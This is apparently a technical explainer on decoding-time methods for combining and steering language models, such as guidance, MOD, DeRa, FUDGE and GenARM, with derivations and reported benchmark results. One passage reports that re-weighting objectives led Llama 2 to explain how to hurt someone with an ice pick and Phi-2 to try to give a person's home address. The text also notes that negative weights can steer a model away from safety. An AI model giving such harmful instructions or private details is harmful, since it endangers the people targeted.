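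Tests on the Llama 2 chat model also used a simple autocompletion table that guesses the next token. Formulas with two terms needed between 1.03 and 1.12 model runs per token instead of 2. One four-term formula needed 1.44 instead of 4, which matches the "up to 64%" saving the paper reports. Another four-term formula needed 1.32, a saving of 67%. Time per token fell less than the number of runs. The slower of these two formulas took 46.1 milliseconds per token, down from 97.0, while the chat model alone took 24.9.

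### One model under two prompts

Contrasting a model with itself is also the idea behind classifier-free guidance, a technique that Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted from image generation. The model processes the text once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

log P(x) + γ [log P(x | prompt) − log P(x)]

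The result goes through the softmax as usual. With γ = 0, the model ignores the prompt, and with γ = 1, it generates text normally. Values above 1 strengthen the prompt's influence. The name reflects Bayes' rule, by which P(x | prompt)/P(x) serves as a classifier that scores how well the text fits the prompt. In model arithmetic, 2M_formal − M is the same formula with γ = 2.

Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance at γ = 1.5 with ordinary generation for 15 models on nine tests. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, guidance raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 73.6 to 81.3 percent. This is higher than the 77.9 percent scored by PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Guidance nearly doubles the computation.

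The gains were less consistent on other tests. All 15 models got worse on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and all four LLaMA models also got worse on TriviaQA's trivia questions and BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Giving the prompt more weight plausibly helps when the answer depends on a passage in it, as on LAMBADA. But BoolQ prompts also include a passage, so this can't fully explain the results.

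The second run can use a different prompt instead of none. Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024) used this in a revised version of *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* to make a chatbot follow style instructions. They contrasted an instruction to write, for example, "a sad response" with the default instruction to write "an appropriate response". The two instructions are otherwise identical, so the contrast isolates the requested mood, much as DExperts isolates toxicity by training both of its models on comments.

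People cast 611 votes comparing guided and unguided answers without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, they judged that the guided answer followed the style instruction better 75 percent of the time. The guided answers were no less relevant to the user's question, with people judging them more relevant in 52 percent of comparisons.

Guidance starts to hurt at much lower strengths on tasks that require correct reasoning. On school mathematics, accuracy fell once γ exceeded 1.5, although the answers remained correctly formatted. A small programming model, CodeGen 350M, solved 11.0 percent of problems on the first try without guidance, 11.8 percent at γ = 1.1 and 8.6 percent at γ = 2. With 100 attempts per problem, even mild guidance lowered the share solved from 22.0 to 20.1 percent. Guidance makes the attempts more alike, so they are less likely to include a rare correct solution.

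### A pair of prompts for each objective

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) extended contrasting prompts to several objectives, each with an adjustable weight. Its method, MCA, gives each objective an expert prompt that encourages it and an adversarial prompt that discourages it.

To write the prompts, the program first collects several answers to the same question and scores them with a reward model. It then shows a language model the best answers as examples to get better ones, and the worst answers to get worse ones. After three rounds, a stronger model compares the best and worst answers and describes the difference as an instruction. The expert prompt for helpfulness is an instruction to go beyond basic answers and anticipate follow-up questions. For the main dataset, all the objectives share one adversarial prompt, which is an instruction to give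 bare minimum answers in a monotone voice and to encourage crime.

MCA combines the prompts in a different way from model arithmetic:

P(x) ∝ Σᵢ wᵢ P(x | expert promptᵢ) / P(x | adversarial promptᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of objective i. The formula averages the ratios, whereas a weighted sum of logits would multiply them. Suppose one token has ratios of 9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and another has 2 for both. With equal weights, the averages are 4.55 and 2, so MCA ranks the first token higher. Multiplying the ratios, each raised to the power ½, gives 0.95 and 2, which ranks the second higher. Averaging lets a high helpfulness ratio offset a low harmlessness ratio. The formula also leaves out the model's ordinary predictions, so, like contrastive decoding, it needs a filter against improbable tokens.

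Fu and colleagues tested MCA on Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. When they steered towards one objective at a time, Phi-2's average reward for helpfulness rose from 1.43 to 1.76 and its reward for harmlessness from −0.53 to −0.20. For a Llama 2 model already trained by reinforcement learning, the average of the two rewards rose only from 2.73 to 2.83.

Varying the weights spread the results along a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Combining only the expert prompts gave worse trade-offs, so the adversarial prompt helps.

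The weights can change how a model responds to a harmful request. When asked how to hurt a person with an ice pick, Llama 2 replied "Hi there" at a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, which scored well for harmlessness and very badly for helpfulness. At 0.9 on helpfulness, it explained how to do it. But when a user asked for a baseball player's home address, Phi-2 tried to supply a location even at the most cautious of the three settings.

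The helpfulness reward became more closely tied to answer length with each round of prompt construction, so Fu and colleagues stopped after the third round. Some of the measured gain in helpfulness may therefore reflect longer answers.

### When attributes overlap

A prompt for one attribute often introduces others. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a formal model with one that speaks like a child. The child's tone implies informality, so adding the two weakens the formality the user asked for.

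Their method, Palette, derives new coefficients by trying to minimise the information that the models' predictions share once the final token is known. The derived coefficient is 1 + 1/p, where p is the token's probability under the attribute's model. Because this becomes enormous for unlikely tokens, Yang and colleagues replace it in practice with

c = 2 + e^(−p)

and multiply the attribute's log-probability by both c and the chosen strength. They also add a small term based on 1 − p, but varying its size made no consistent difference to sentiment.

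The practical version of c only ranges from 2.37 to 3, so Palette is close to an ordinary weighted sum in which every attribute counts two to three times as much relative to the base model. The coefficient also depends only on the attribute's own model, so the final formula doesn't measure whether two attributes overlap.

To test overlap between attributes, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B two prompts for continuing film reviews. One asked for non-toxic but slightly negative text, and the other asked for a very positive tone. They varied the strength of the first prompt from 0.1 to 1.0 times that of the second. Average positivity was 0.556 for Palette, 0.533 for the weighted sum and 0.442 for the union. When they reversed the sentiments, Palette led the weighted sum by 1.3 points.

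Palette's lead was 2.2 points with the conflicting prompt at its weakest and 1.0 at its strongest, with no upward trend in between. If Palette worked by resolving the conflict, its lead should have grown as that prompt got stronger. The weighted sum also lost only about a point over the whole range, so there was little conflict to resolve. A simpler explanation is that Palette gives both prompts more weight relative to the base model, and the positive prompt is the more forceful of the two.

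Palette's text had a perplexity of 6.56, compared with 15.51 for the weighted sum. The lower perplexity is weak evidence of better writing, because Palette's coefficients can add up to more than one for unlikely tokens, which sharpens the distribution.

On the /pol/ messages, Palette lowered toxicity to 0.159 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.199 for the union formula of Dekoninck and colleagues. It did slightly worse than that formula on Pythia and MPT. Palette also used three prompts in this test, for low toxicity, positive sentiment and fluency, so the Llama 2 result doesn't isolate the effect of the new coefficients.

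## Why should weighted logits serve a weighted set of goals?

In the methods so far, a coefficient of 0.6 on a formal model gives more formal text than 0.3, but only experiments can show how much more. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and argued that its weights on the models are also weights on the goals. Suppose one model was trained for helpfulness and another for safety. Under certain conditions, giving their logits weights of 0.7 and 0.3 should produce the same text as a single model trained on a reward that counts helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

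If this works, it saves a lot of training. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible settings. Retraining would mean training a separate model for each, whereas MOD needs only three models.

### The ideal model for one reward

Reinforcement learning usually pulls a model in two directions. It raises the average reward, and it penalises departure from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. Without the penalty, the model can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. For a given prompt, training tries to find the distribution P that maximises

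J(P) = Σ P(y) R(y) − β KL(P‖P_ref)

Here y is a whole response, the sum runs over all possible responses, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

The solution turns out to be

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

R(y) = β log(P*(y)/P_ref(y)) + β log Z

Then write out the KL divergence in J(P) and substitute this expression for R(y):

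J(P) = Σ P(y) [β log(P*(y)/P_ref(y)) + β log Z − β log(P(y)/P_ref(y))]

The terms in P_ref cancel, which leaves

J(P) = β log Z − β KL(P‖P*)

The first part of the last line doesn't depend on P, and the KL divergence is zero only when P = P*, so P* is the best possible model. Any other model scores lower than P* by β times its KL divergence from P*.

### Several rewards

Now take several models, each ideal for its own reward Rᵢ, with the same reference model and the same β:

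Pᵢ(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

Raise each to the power of its weight and multiply them together:

Π Pᵢ(y)^wᵢ ∝ Π [P_ref(y)^wᵢ × exp(wᵢRᵢ(y)/β)]

Collecting the powers gives

P_ref(y)^(Σwᵢ) × exp(Σ wᵢRᵢ(y)/β)

If the weights sum to one, P_ref appears exactly once, and the result is

P_ref(y) × exp(R_w(y)/β), where R_w = Σ wᵢRᵢ

The ideal model for the weighted reward is proportional to the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight wᵢ. Since multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding logits, MOD adds the models' logits with weights wᵢ. It needs neither the reward functions nor the reference model while generating text. The argument applies to whole responses, but MOD applies the rule one token at a time, which is an approximation.

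An example with three possible responses shows the result in numbers. The reference model considers them equally likely, and β is 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward R₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward R₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ideal model for R₁ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Ideal model for R₂ | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Equal-weight product of the two models | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
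| Average reward | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Ideal model for the average reward | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two models' probabilities | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

For R₁, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing them by their total, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the third row. The product of the two models matches the model tuned on the average reward, although nobody trained the product on that reward.

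Averaging the probabilities ranks response 2, the best compromise, last. On J for the average reward, the product scores 1.090, the untuned reference model 1.083 and the averaged model 1.070, so averaging two well-trained models is worse here than not tuning at all.

### What a weight of one half means

The derivation assumed that every model had the same β. If each has its own, the product is

P_ref(y) × exp(Σ (wᵢ/βᵢ) Rᵢ(y))

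so what counts is the weight divided by the penalty, wᵢ/βᵢ. Suppose the second model in the example had been trained with β = 0.5. Equal weights would then give (0.16, 0.42, 0.42), as though R₂ counted twice as much as R₁. Restoring the balance takes weights of ⅔ and ⅓. The combination then serves both rewards equally, with a penalty of 0.75, which lies between the two original strengths.

Doubling a reward has the same effect as halving β, and rewards have no natural unit. If one reward model scores responses between 0 and 1 and another between −10 and 10, equal weights on the models trained with them would not give the two objectives equal importance.

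Models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) have a less visible version of this problem. DPO learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, without a separate reward model. The reward is only implied by how far training shifted the probabilities. The preference data can set the scale of this implied reward. If people prefer one response to another 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1, because the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that nothing in DPO fixes the scale. But the scale reflects how consistently people chose, not how much the objective matters. If they always agree, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and the scale depends on when training stops.

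Karmakar and colleagues use implied rewards to choose between candidate continuations. They prove that a model's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores, so a model with widely spread scores can dominate despite a small weight. To correct this, they subtract the mean of each model's scores for the current candidates and divide by the standard deviation. This changes which weights lead to which trade-offs, but doesn't make new trade-offs available. But when all the candidates are about equally safe, as they would be for a cake recipe, dividing by a tiny spread turns trivial differences in safety into large ones.

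The strength of the penalty, β, also determines how much the weights affect the output. With a large β, every model stays close to the reference, so the models make similar predictions and changing their weights has little effect. *MPO* (2025), which learns weights for mixing single-objective models, found more distinct weights when the penalty was weak and suggests this explanation.

### Changing the penalty after training

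The same algebra makes it possible to change β without retraining. Give the tuned model a weight of λ and the reference model the remaining 1 − λ:

P_ref(y)^(1−λ) × [P_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)]^λ = P_ref(y) × exp(λR(y)/β)

The result is the ideal model for a penalty of β/λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this method DeRa. In terms of logits, it is

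z_ref + λ(z_tuned − z_ref)

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. Values above 1 imitate a weaker penalty than the one used in training. For R₁ in the example, λ = ½ gives (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), the same as training with β = 2, and λ = 2 gives (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), the same as training with β = 0.5.

DeRa also allows a fairly direct test of the theory, because its predictions can be compared with retrained models. Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at those strengths. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models generally performed about equally well, even for λ above 1. The DeRa results also indicated that the original penalty was too strong, and retraining confirmed this.

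DeRa matched retraining less closely on a second measure, how often a model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred. The gap widened as λ increased. When the task was to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, the model added fewer claims of its own at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and lost coherence. λ also multiplies any error in the difference between the two models' logits, so a failure at high values isn't surprising.

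DeRa doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because it runs two models. Liu and colleagues therefore also suggest using it to find a good penalty and then training one model with that penalty. They tried this on Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with a penalty of β = 0.1. Using DeRa, they estimated that doubling the penalty would barely affect the model's answers to general questions. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on such questions, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's ability in mathematics.

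With several rewards, the weights no longer have to sum to one if the reference model takes up the difference:

P_ref(y)^(1 − Σλᵢ) × Π Pᵢ(y)^λᵢ

The ratios between the weights then set the balance of objectives, and their sum sets the overall strength. In the three-response example, giving both models a weight of 1 gives the reference model a weight of −1. The combination then optimizes for the sum of the two rewards instead of their average, which raises the probability of response 2 from 0.39 to 0.45. Without the reference term, the same weights would also square the reference model's probabilities. A weight can also be negative, which steers the text away from an objective, including safety. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the algebra, including the version with several rewards, to diffusion models, which generate their output by gradually removing noise.

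### How much do imperfect models matter?

No real model is the exact solution to its training problem. Shi and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can cost:

loss ≤ 2 × exp(C) × L

The loss is the KL divergence of the combined model from the ideal one, and multiplying it by β gives the shortfall in penalised reward. L is the largest error in any model's log-probability for any whole response. C is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference to each model, trained or ideal. The proof uses C to guarantee that the models overlap enough to keep their product from becoming tiny before rescaling.

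A simpler argument shows that C isn't needed. If each model's probability for a response is off by a factor of at most e^L, the weighted product is also off by at most that factor, and so is the total used for rescaling. The final probability is therefore off by a factor of at most e^(2L), and the KL divergence can't exceed 2L.

Even this version is very loose. Suppose training for R₂ in the example stopped early and left the second model where β = 2 would have put it, at (0.17, 0.36, 0.47). Its largest error is on response 1, where L is 0.79. Shi and colleagues' bound allows a loss of 2.2 and the simpler one allows 1.6, but the actual loss is 0.022. A small loss can still change the output. The combination is now (0.40, 0.35, 0.24), so a program that always picks the most probable response would choose response 1 instead of response 2.

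The bound is even looser for long texts. Even if a model's probability for every token is within 1 percent of the ideal, the errors may all go in the same direction for some 200-token response, which makes L about 2. With errors of 10 percent, L could reach 19. Because L is a maximum over all possible responses, including gibberish that no model would write, it can be huge even when the model is accurate on ordinary text. The bound guarantees that the combination approaches the ideal as the models improve, but we can't use it to predict how well a particular set of models will do. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis treats each response's probability as freely adjustable, which isn't true of a neural network.

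The product is still the consensus described in the first section even if the models are far from ideal. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) note in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that this holds however the models were trained. The weights then describe a compromise between the models, but whether it is also a compromise between the rewards depends on the training.

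### When the models have different starting points

The reference model appears once in the final formula only because all the tuned models share it. If each has its own, the product becomes

Π P_ref,ᵢ(y)^wᵢ × exp(Σ wᵢRᵢ(y)/β)

A product of all the reference models now replaces the single reference. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this is the exact solution when training penalises departure from several reference models at once, with the same weights. The proof uses the same identity as the one for model arithmetic.

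So the combination is still ideal for some objective, but the weights now set the balance between starting models as well as between goals. Raising the weight on a safety model also pulls the text towards the knowledge and style of the model that safety training started from. If that model knows less about medicine, medical answers may get worse for reasons unrelated to safety. One of the MOD experiments mixes a 7-billion-parameter programming model with two 13-billion-parameter models, so the simple derivation doesn't cover it. Training with several references has also had little testing. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the experiments accompanying the exact solution used only two references.

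### Other penalties

KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences. These apply a function f to the ratio P(y)/P_ref(y) and average the result over responses drawn from the reference model. The function is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, and f(1) = 0. For the KL penalty used so far, f(x) = x log x.

At the optimum, each model satisfies

Rᵢ(y) = β f′(Pᵢ(y)/P_ref(y)) + constant

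where f′ is the slope of f. The reward can therefore be recovered from the model, up to a constant. The general recipe is to convert each model's ratios into rewards, take the weighted average of the rewards, and convert the result back into probabilities. For the KL penalty, f′(x) = log x + 1, so averaging rewards means averaging logarithms, which gives the product.

Training with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(P_ref‖P), has f′(x) = −1/x, and MOD's rule becomes

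P(y) ∝ 1 / Σ (wᵢ/Pᵢ(y))

This is a harmonic mean, which penalizes low probabilities more than the product does. Models A and B in the first section have probabilities of (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.19, 0.80). The harmonic mean of these gives (0.09, 0.83, 0.09), while the product gives (0.24, 0.52, 0.24).

This rule leaves out the constant. Under the original KL penalty, the omission doesn't change the result, because the constant disappears when the probabilities are rescaled, but under most other penalties it does. If the reference model assigns equal probability to the three tokens, the exact combination of A and B is (0.02, 0.96, 0.02).

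Shi and colleagues justify leaving out the constant by changing the problem. They prove that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a threshold, the one their rule ranks first is the most probable under the reference model. However, they set the threshold at the weighted reward of the response the rule picks, so the result guarantees only that no other response has both a higher probability under the reference model and a weighted reward at least as high. In the example with three equally likely responses, all three meet that condition, including the two with lower average reward. For the ordinary KL penalty, the earlier derivation is much more informative.

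Some penalties, such as chi-squared divergence, for which f(x) = (x − 1)², make it impossible to recover the rewards. With this penalty and β = 0.5, the ideal model for R₁ is (0.67, 0.33, 0). The model would be the same if response 3 had a reward of −5 instead of 0, because the probability of response 3 can't go below zero. Combining this model with another requires knowing which reward is correct, since averaging R₁ with R₂ gives response 3 a reward of 1 if its R₁ reward is 0, but −1.5 if it is −5.

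Shi and colleagues give an even simpler case, with no penalty. Response 1 has a reward of 1 for the first objective and −1 for the second, and response 2 has the reverse. Response 3 has a reward of 0 for both objectives, and response 4 has ½ for both. The first model always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2, but response 4 has the highest average reward. Swapping the rewards of responses 3 and 4 makes response 3 the best answer but leaves both models unchanged, so no rule that uses only the models can be right in both cases.

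They prove that the same failure can occur whenever the slope of f stays finite as the ratio approaches zero. Any method that uses only the models and the weights, including parameter merging, then falls short by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. The KL penalty avoids this because its slope becomes infinitely steep, so the ideal model never reduces a response's probability to zero. In theory, that probability still contains information about the response's reward. In practice, the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion in a trained model may be mostly noise.

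### Reading a difference in logits as a reward

Solving the ideal form for the reward gives β times the logarithm of P_tuned/P_ref, plus a constant. Mitchell and colleagues used this formula to interpret what a small model learns during tuning. The same interpretation applies to DExperts, even though its expert and anti-expert had only ordinary language-model training.

Define the implied reward of a response as

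r(y) = log(P⁺(y)/P⁻(y))

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert. The DExperts formula, applied to whole responses, is then

P(y) ∝ P_base(y) × exp(α r(y))

This is the ideal model for the reward r, with the base model as the reference and β = 1/α. Doubling the steering strength is therefore the same as halving the penalty. In the earlier example with "her", "his" and "a", the implied rewards are −1.10, 0.92 and 0.41. The steering strength of 2 in the toxicity experiment corresponds to a penalty of 0.5.

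The algebra holds for any two models that give every response a probability above zero. This is a weakness, because two models unrelated to toxicity would also imply a reward, and DExperts would optimise it in the same way. Whether the reward measures what it should depends on the training data, which is another reason to train the expert and anti-expert on the same kind of text.

Shi and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for models trained on example texts, treating that training as though it had optimised a hidden reward with a KL penalty. This lets them extend proxy-tuning to several objectives:

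z_large + Σ wᵢzᵢ − z_untuned

Here the zᵢ are the logits of small models, each tuned from the same untuned small model for a different objective, and the weights sum to one. The formula would let someone steer a large model towards several goals by tuning only small ones. They propose it but do not test it. It assumes that the small models' implied rewards are also right for the large model's responses. The earlier results on mathematics and code suggest that this is less likely for skills than for style.

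## What is lost by combining models one token at a time?

The argument for MOD's weights relies on multiplying the probabilities that the models assign to whole responses. In practice, MOD combines the models' predictions for the next token, rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one, picks a token and repeats the process for the next one. The two procedures usually give different results.

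### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens. Two models each assign probability 0.5 to "a" and 0.5 to "b" as the first token. After "a", the first model assigns probability 0.9 to "x" and 0.1 to "y", and the second does the reverse. After "b", both models assign 0.5 to "x" and 0.5 to "y".

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Whole-response product | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
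| a x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| a y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| b y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

In the equal-weight product over whole responses, "a x" and "a y" each get √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, and the other two each get 0.25. The four values add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the fourth column. A response drawn from the product therefore starts with "a" 37.5 percent of the time.

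Token-by-token combination starts with "a" 50 percent of the time, because both models give it that probability. After "a", "x" and "y" each get √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and rescaling these values to sum to 1 makes each 0.5.

That rescaling causes the difference. After "a", the two values of 0.3 add up to only 0.6 because the models disagree, whereas after "b" the total is 1. The whole-response product keeps the 0.6 as a penalty on starting with "a", so "a" scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and "b" scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Token-by-token combination discards the 0.6, and by then the program has already chosen "a".

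In general, the correct score for a candidate token x is

p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × F(x)

F(x) is a sum over every possible continuation of x. Each term is the product of the two models' probabilities for that continuation, with each probability raised to the power of its model's weight. If the weights are positive and sum to one, F(x) is 1 when the models agree on everything that follows and less than 1 when they don't. Combining the models one token at a time leaves F out, so each step ignores how much they will disagree later. This does no harm if F is the same for every candidate. Calculating F exactly is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of just ten tokens.

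The gap can grow as responses get longer. If "a" led to three disagreements in a row like the one in the example, F would be 0.6³, or about 0.22. Responses sampled from the whole-response product would then start with "a" 18 percent of the time, while those sampled by token-by-token combination would still do so half the time.

The example also shows how much reward is lost. Suppose the reference model considers all four responses equally likely and β is 1. The two models are then ideal for two rewards whose average is −0.51 for responses starting with "a" and 0 for those starting with "b". Token-by-token combination gives each response a probability of 0.25, as the reference model does, so it doesn't favour the better ones. Its penalised reward is 0.03 below the best possible.

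MOD normally uses greedy decoding, which can miss the best response for the same reason. If both models gave "a" a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding would choose it and produce a response that scores 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165. Either response starting with "b" would score 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. Greedy decoding can make this mistake with a single model too, so combining models isn't the only cause.

### Measuring the gap

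Chan and colleagues measured the difference using their two GPT-2 prompts about a favourite physicist and a favourite author. They generated 200 completions with a search guided by the token-by-token scores, then scored each under both procedures. Token-by-token combination gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Openings such as "a" and "my" are likely under both prompts, so they score well before the rest of the completion is known.

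As a check, the researchers scored the same completions under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090 with the token-by-token combination, the latter being statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This example uses one pair of prompts on an old model, and it probably overstates the problem for MOD. Chan and colleagues describe multiplying the two probabilities, which means using coefficients of 1 and 1. When the coefficients sum to two, combining token by token differs from combining whole responses even if the models are identical, because squaring the probability of a whole response penalises any opening that leaves many continuations possible. "A" leaves many more possible than "Carl" does. MOD's weights sum to one, so the two procedures differ only when the models disagree.

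### Predicting the finished text

The missing factor F depends on text that doesn't exist yet, so one remedy is to train a small model to make predictions from unfinished text. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) does this for attributes. It multiplies the base model's probabilities by those of a predictor, much as GeDi does, but the predictor estimates how likely the finished text is to have the attribute. If this estimate is correct for the base model's own continuations, choosing one token at a time loses nothing. To train the predictor, Yang and Klein cut labelled texts off at different points and give each piece the label of the complete text.

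The clearest test in "FUDGE: Controlled Text Generation With Future Discriminators" was to complete rhyming couplets. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The new line had to alternate unstressed and stressed syllables, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence after exactly ten syllables. A classifier that judged only the text so far would not help with the rhyme until the last word.

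FUDGE met all the requirements 44 percent of the time. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task managed 21 percent, and both the unsteered model and PPLM scored zero. In one example, FUDGE needed a rhyme for "fear" and had three syllables left. "Clear" would have fitted the rhyme but come too early, so it wrote "pretty" first and then "clear". (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 percent of the time, but Yang and Klein attribute this to the narrowness of their automatic check.)

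The comparison with PPLM doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because PPLM's predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor. FUDGE needed 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 to train its predictors, and it considered only the 200 most likely tokens at each step to save time. With FUDGE, perplexity rose to 70.9 from 44.3 for the unsteered model, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

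For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added their log-probabilities. This assumes that the requirements are independent, which is reasonable for metre and rhyme but not for objectives that conflict. Suppose, after some token, half the possible endings are helpful but harmful, and the other half are harmless but unhelpful. Each predictor would correctly output 0.5, and the product would be 0.25, although the true probability of satisfying both objectives is zero. So FUDGE accounts for how likely the finished text is to have each attribute, but it can still miss a conflict between them.

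### Learning the value of an unfinished text

Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to rewards. It uses a value function, a model that estimates the average reward an unfinished text would receive if the reference model completed it. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for several objectives.

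They train one value function per objective. The reference model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from every unfinished version of each response. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. For given weights, the next token then has the probability

P(x) ∝ P_ref(x) × exp(λ Σ wᵢVᵢ(x))

where Vᵢ(x) is the predicted reward for objective i if the next token is x, and λ plays the role of 1/β.

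In the two-token example, the weighted value is −0.51 after "a" and 0 after "b". With λ = 1, the formula produces responses that start with "a" 37.5 percent of the time, the same share as under the whole-response product. The values predict rewards, which can be added together, so a gain on one objective correctly offsets a loss on the other.

The match is exact here only because both continuations of "a" have the same average reward. Suppose instead that a token led to a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability. Its value would be 0, because the value function averages the rewards of the endings that the reference model would write without steering. But steering would continue after that token and favour the better ending. With λ = 1, the correct value is the logarithm of the average of e² and e⁻², which is about 1.3. An ordinary value function therefore undervalues tokens that could still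 lead to a good outcome.

The method also has to run every value function on every candidate token. To reduce computation, Son and colleagues have the reference model write several candidate blocks of tokens, choose the block with the highest weighted value, and repeat. With 16 candidates at each step, a 200-token response takes 3,200 evaluations per objective with single tokens, but only 160 with blocks of 20. However, the value functions only choose among the candidates, so they can't improve the text if every candidate is bad.

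Another option is to write out continuations instead of predicting their value. Transfer-Q, a 2024 method, does this for each candidate token and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested a reduced version with ten candidates and only 20 tokens of continuation for each. It still took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens with a 7B model, compared with 7 seconds for their own method.

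### Rewards for single tokens

GenARM trains a reward model that scores each token directly. The reward model has the form of a language model, and the reward for a response is its log-probability under that model:

r(y) = Σ log P_r(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Training uses the same kind of preference pairs as DPO and adjusts the model until the preferred response gets the higher total. In a model trained for harmlessness, words such as "respect" and "kind" got high scores, and "ignore" and "cruel" got low ones. To generate text, the program combines the scores with the base model's predictions in the usual way:

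P(yₜ) ∝ P_base(yₜ) × P_r(yₜ)^(1/β)

For several objectives, it multiplies in one reward model for each, with exponents of wᵢ/β.

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with DPO, which tunes the model itself, and with three methods that guide an untuned model using ordinary reward models trained on complete responses. GPT-4 judged the responses to 300 prompts.

| Method | What it scores | Wins against DPO (%) | Losses to DPO (%) | Seconds for 128 tokens |
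|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | The unfinished text | 24.4 | 70.7 | 7.74 |
| Transfer-Q | Short continuations | 31.0 | 63.6 | 130.53 |
| CARDS | Short segments | 37.9 | 54.0 | 87.09 |
| GenARM | Each token | 48.0 | 45.1 | 7.28 |

ARGS and GenARM take about the same time, so the main difference is how they score unfinished text. A reward model trained only on complete responses is unreliable on fragments. In another test, ARGS often produced gibberish as responses got longer.

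GenARM avoids that problem, but its token-by-token combination still differs from the whole-response product. Xu and colleagues prove that a reward model of this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and conclude that GenARM can steer the base model to any distribution an ordinary reward model could. That is true of the whole-response formula, but GenARM rescales the probabilities after each token. If the first model in the two-token example were the base model and the second the reward model, with β = 1, responses would start with "a" 26 percent of the time under the whole-response formula and 50 percent of the time under GenARM.

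A different set of token scores would make the token-by-token formula correct. But training compares only the total scores of complete responses, so it doesn't steer the model towards that set.

### Training one reward model for all the weights

With several objectives, GenARM trains each reward model independently, so their scores can conflict. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single reward model that takes the objective weights as an input. The weights change the model's predictions by controlling a small matrix inside it. At each training step, the program picks random weights, applies them to the model, calculates the error on each objective's preference data and minimises the weighted sum of these errors.

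PARM uses a single reward model, so it can learn during training how to handle conflicts between objectives, which isn't possible when separate reward models are multiplied at each token. PARM still multiplies its reward model by the base model's predictions and rescales at every token, so the loss from that step remains. *UniARM* (2026) also aims for a single reward model, and describes this as combining parameters within one model instead of combining the outputs of several.

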